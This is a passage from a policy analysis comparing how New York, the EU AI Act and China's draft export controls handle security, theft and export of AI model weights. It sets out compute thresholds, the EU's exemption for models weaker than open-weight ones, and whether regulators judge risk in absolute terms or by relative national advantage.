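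The Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* confirms the amended thresholds, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* calls the two states' framework requirements identical. New York's framework must therefore also cover security for unreleased weights. It must also address catastrophic risk from models that a company uses only internally (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *The RAISE Act*), which are often the models a thief would most want.

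### The European Union: a category that follows the frontier

The EU's AI Act has a special category for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The risk must come from high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. The risk must also have a significant effect on the EU market, through the model's reach or through harm to, for example, public health, safety or fundamental rights.

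A model belongs in this category partly because of the harm it could do and partly because it is at the frontier. In principle, a model could lose its high-impact status when better ones appeared, even if it was as dangerous as before. But the comparison is with the best models anywhere, so it doesn't measure what a particular thief would gain or which country is ahead.

People who drafted the EU's code for such models worried that the compute threshold would no longer match this definition. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, they wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have systemic risk obligations. A fixed threshold covers more companies as compute gets cheaper, including some whose models are far from the frontier.

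The table applies the thresholds to three hypothetical models, using the formula from the US diffusion rule (6 × weights × tokens). It includes China's draft thresholds, which also depend on a model's number of parameters, roughly the same as its number of weights.

| Model | Training operations | EU presumption | California and New York | China's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 billion weights, 15 trillion tokens | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | Covered | Not covered | Covered only if among the world's ten best |
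| 2 trillion weights, 5 trillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁵ | Covered | Not covered | Covered, because of its size |
| 1 trillion weights, 20 trillion tokens | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Covered | Covered | Covered |

The formula overstates the compute for models that use only some of their weights on each token, as many large models now do.

### The EU's security commitment and its exemption

The Act requires adequate cybersecurity for models with systemic risk and for the physical infrastructure they run on. The European Commission published a Code of Practice in July 2025 to help companies comply. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as voluntary. In Commitment 6, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, signatories promise to protect their models well enough that the systemic risks from theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release are acceptable. The protection lasts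 until the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them.

Each signatory sets a "Security Goal" that identifies the attackers it intends to stop, and chooses its defences accordingly. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists some possible measures, including preventing unauthorised network access and protecting against insiders. In the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), signatories also recognise that they should consider the software someone might build around a model and the computing power available to run it. Both are worth considering when judging a theft, because a thief can supply them.

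So far this is an absolute test, since it depends on whether the risk from a theft is acceptable. But Commitment 6 does not apply if the model's capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" whose weights anyone can download.

In the symbols used earlier, the EU exemption applies when *C* is less than *O*, the capability of the best open-weight model. Like the exemption in the US diffusion rule, it compares marginal risk, not relative advantage, so a rival's secret progress does not affect it. But the US rule compared training compute, which may not reflect a difference in ability that the EU's comparison would show.

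The exemption gives no method for comparing models with different strengths. Suppose there are three:

| Model | Coding | Biology | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model | 70 | 60 | 65 |
| Open model X | 80 | 50 | 65 |
| Open model Y | 60 | 75 | 67.5 |

The closed model is inferior to Y by average score and is therefore exempt on that reading. It is not inferior to either open model if each ability is compared separately, because it is better than X at biology and better than Y at coding. Comparing abilities separately is safer but can require protection that achieves little, because a thief can download both open models, use X for coding and Y for biology, and do better at each than with the stolen model. The theft would help mainly with tasks that need both abilities in one model.

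The exemption covers only the security commitment, so the developer still has to assess and reduce other systemic risks from the model. This is reasonable if a thief could download a better model for free. But open models are only a few months behind in general ability, so the commitment might apply to a new closed model for less than a year. The best open models are Chinese, so the Chinese government's decisions about what companies may publish affect how long European signatories have to guard their own models.

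### China's draft export controls

In July 2026 Trivium China, a research firm, discussed reports that China's commerce ministry was talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai) about export controls on model weights. On October 16 the commerce and science ministries published a draft in Announcement No. 48 (商务部 (2026)). The draft would add 40 technologies, 23 in AI and the rest in biomedicine and solar power, to a list of banned and restricted exports. The public could comment until November 15, and exporters must register transfers of the listed technologies until the final version takes effect.

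The AI entries are based on several grounds. The table gives examples, with details from the magazine article *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣智慧, 2026). Companies need a licence to export restricted technology and cannot export banned technology at all.

| Technology | Proposed treatment | Main ground |
|---|---|---|
| AI that generates and mutates malicious code | Banned | Hazard |
| AI-assisted search for software flaws | Restricted | Hazard |
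| Large models trained on the country's "core data" | Banned | Secrecy |
| Large models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more, with 2 trillion parameters or more, or among the world's ten best | Restricted | Size or rank |
| Agents that can plan chains of at least 20 steps or use at least 200 outside tools, with high accuracy | Restricted, or banned if high-performing and built mainly for defence, core government or critical infrastructure | General ability and use |
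| AI chip designs for 14-nanometre manufacturing or better | Restricted | Technical level |

The ban on models trained on core data fits neither test. *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (玉渊谭天, 2026), a commentary from a state broadcaster's account, explains that a model trained on such data is controlled whatever its size. A weak model might not give a rival any useful ability or help a terrorist, but it could still reveal secrets from its training data.

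The ministry's main stated aim is safety. In answers published in 金融界's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), a spokesperson warned that attackers could use AI-generated malware against critical infrastructure, defence and government systems, and that non-state actors who obtained it could endanger China's security and everyone else's. The spokesperson also wanted to ensure that AI "remains under human control", as translated in Chan's *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (2026). These are arguments for the absolute test, and they apply equally to a criminal gang and to the United States.

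Other parts of the draft depend on a model being ahead of its rivals. A model in the world's top ten stops meeting that condition once enough better models appear, though it may still meet another condition. The ministry also promised to remove technology from the list promptly once it was no longer advanced. This promise makes sense for technology that China controls because of the advantage it gives, but it would be strange for malware, which can be dangerous for years after better malware exists.

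### What the draft leaves out

The draft does not cover technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers. Publishing a new model would qualify for an automatic licence, and 谢 and 黄 (2026) report in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* that this would be granted almost immediately. According to 荣智慧, Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all have more than 2 trillion parameters, but only ERNIE 5.0 is closed, so it does not qualify for the exemption for public technology. DeepSeek V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters and ranks in the top ten, is exempt because its weights are public.

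Allowing open release would be hard to justify under a strict use of either test, because any criminal can use a dangerous model once it is published and every rival gets the full advantage of an advanced one. The ministry allows it because it wants to support an open-source ecosystem, which may bring China influence and users. According to the state commentary, DeepSeek and MiniMax have registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing, so the interim rules do not seem to have stopped them.

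Selling access to a restricted model through an app or programming interface would not count as an export either. Installing it on computers abroad would, though lower-risk arrangements, such as a Chinese company's own overseas cloud, would get automatic licences and similar help. The ministry evidently cares who ends up holding the technology. This approach does nothing to stop foreign companies from distilling Chinese models.

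Export licences would not stop a break-in either. The state commentary mentions illegal transfers of core technology and sensitive technology that leaves the country disguised as commercial cooperation, but the registration rules cover sales, licences and changes of ownership. 荣智慧 traces the policy partly to Manus, a company that developed an AI agent in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore. Meta agreed in December 2025 to buy Manus for $2 billion to $2.5 billion, so China stood to lose the technology through an open sale rather than theft. Chinese regulators prohibited the purchase in April 2026, and Manus announced in August that it had ended the deal and become an independent company again.

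### Can a country that is behind protect a lead?

China trails the United States in general AI ability, but it could still apply the relative test to other competitors. A country with weaker models could gain a lot by stealing a Chinese one, even if the United States would gain nothing. China could also apply the test to any particular ability in which it is ahead of the United States. By Z.ai's own figures, for example, GLM-5.3 is slightly better than Anthropic's Mythos 5 at finding software flaws, and AI-assisted searches for such flaws are on the draft list.

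The clearest case is solar power. The draft would ban exports of technology for perovskite solar cells, in which Chinese companies lead the world, according to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), a report in the state newspaper Global Times. An unnamed solar executive told the newspaper that the approach was to open up mature technologies fully while guarding advanced ones. A country can apply the relative test in an industry it leads even if it trails in another.

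The chip entries are harder to explain this way. The most advanced factories are several generations past 14 nanometres, so many of the designs covered would give American companies little they lack, though they could still help a country with a weaker chip industry. China may also want control over technology its companies developed, regardless of who is ahead. Cui Fan, a trade professor, told Global Times that the list protects the country's "economic and technological rights and interests", and 荣智慧 describes it as leverage in international talks on AI.

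The ministry says the list does not target any country, but AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) places it in the context of competition with Washington. Both can be true, because a rule that applies the same technical thresholds to everyone can still be most useful against one rival.

### Why public safety and rivalry lead to different tests

California and New York mainly use the absolute test, and neither law's definition of catastrophic risk depends on another country's progress. The EU also mainly uses the absolute test, although marginal risk takes precedence over the security commitment once a better open model exists. China's draft uses the absolute test for hacking tools and comes closer to the relative test for its most advanced models. Secrecy and national ownership are further concerns in the draft.

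The differences partly reflect what each regulator is responsible for. California's incident reports go to an emergency office, which has to prepare for deaths and damage. It has little reason to ask whether the attackers could have used another model, because the casualties would be the same. The EU regulates AI partly as a matter of product safety across a single market, so its rules apply to any model sold there, whether American, Chinese or French. China's list comes from a ministry that manages trade and has to consider what other countries gain when technology leaves China.

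A regulator concerned with rivalry also has to care about thefts that hurt nobody. If a foreign government stole a harmless chip-design model from a California company, the emergency office would have no critical safety incident to record, but an official trying to protect a national lead in chips might consider the theft the most serious of the year.
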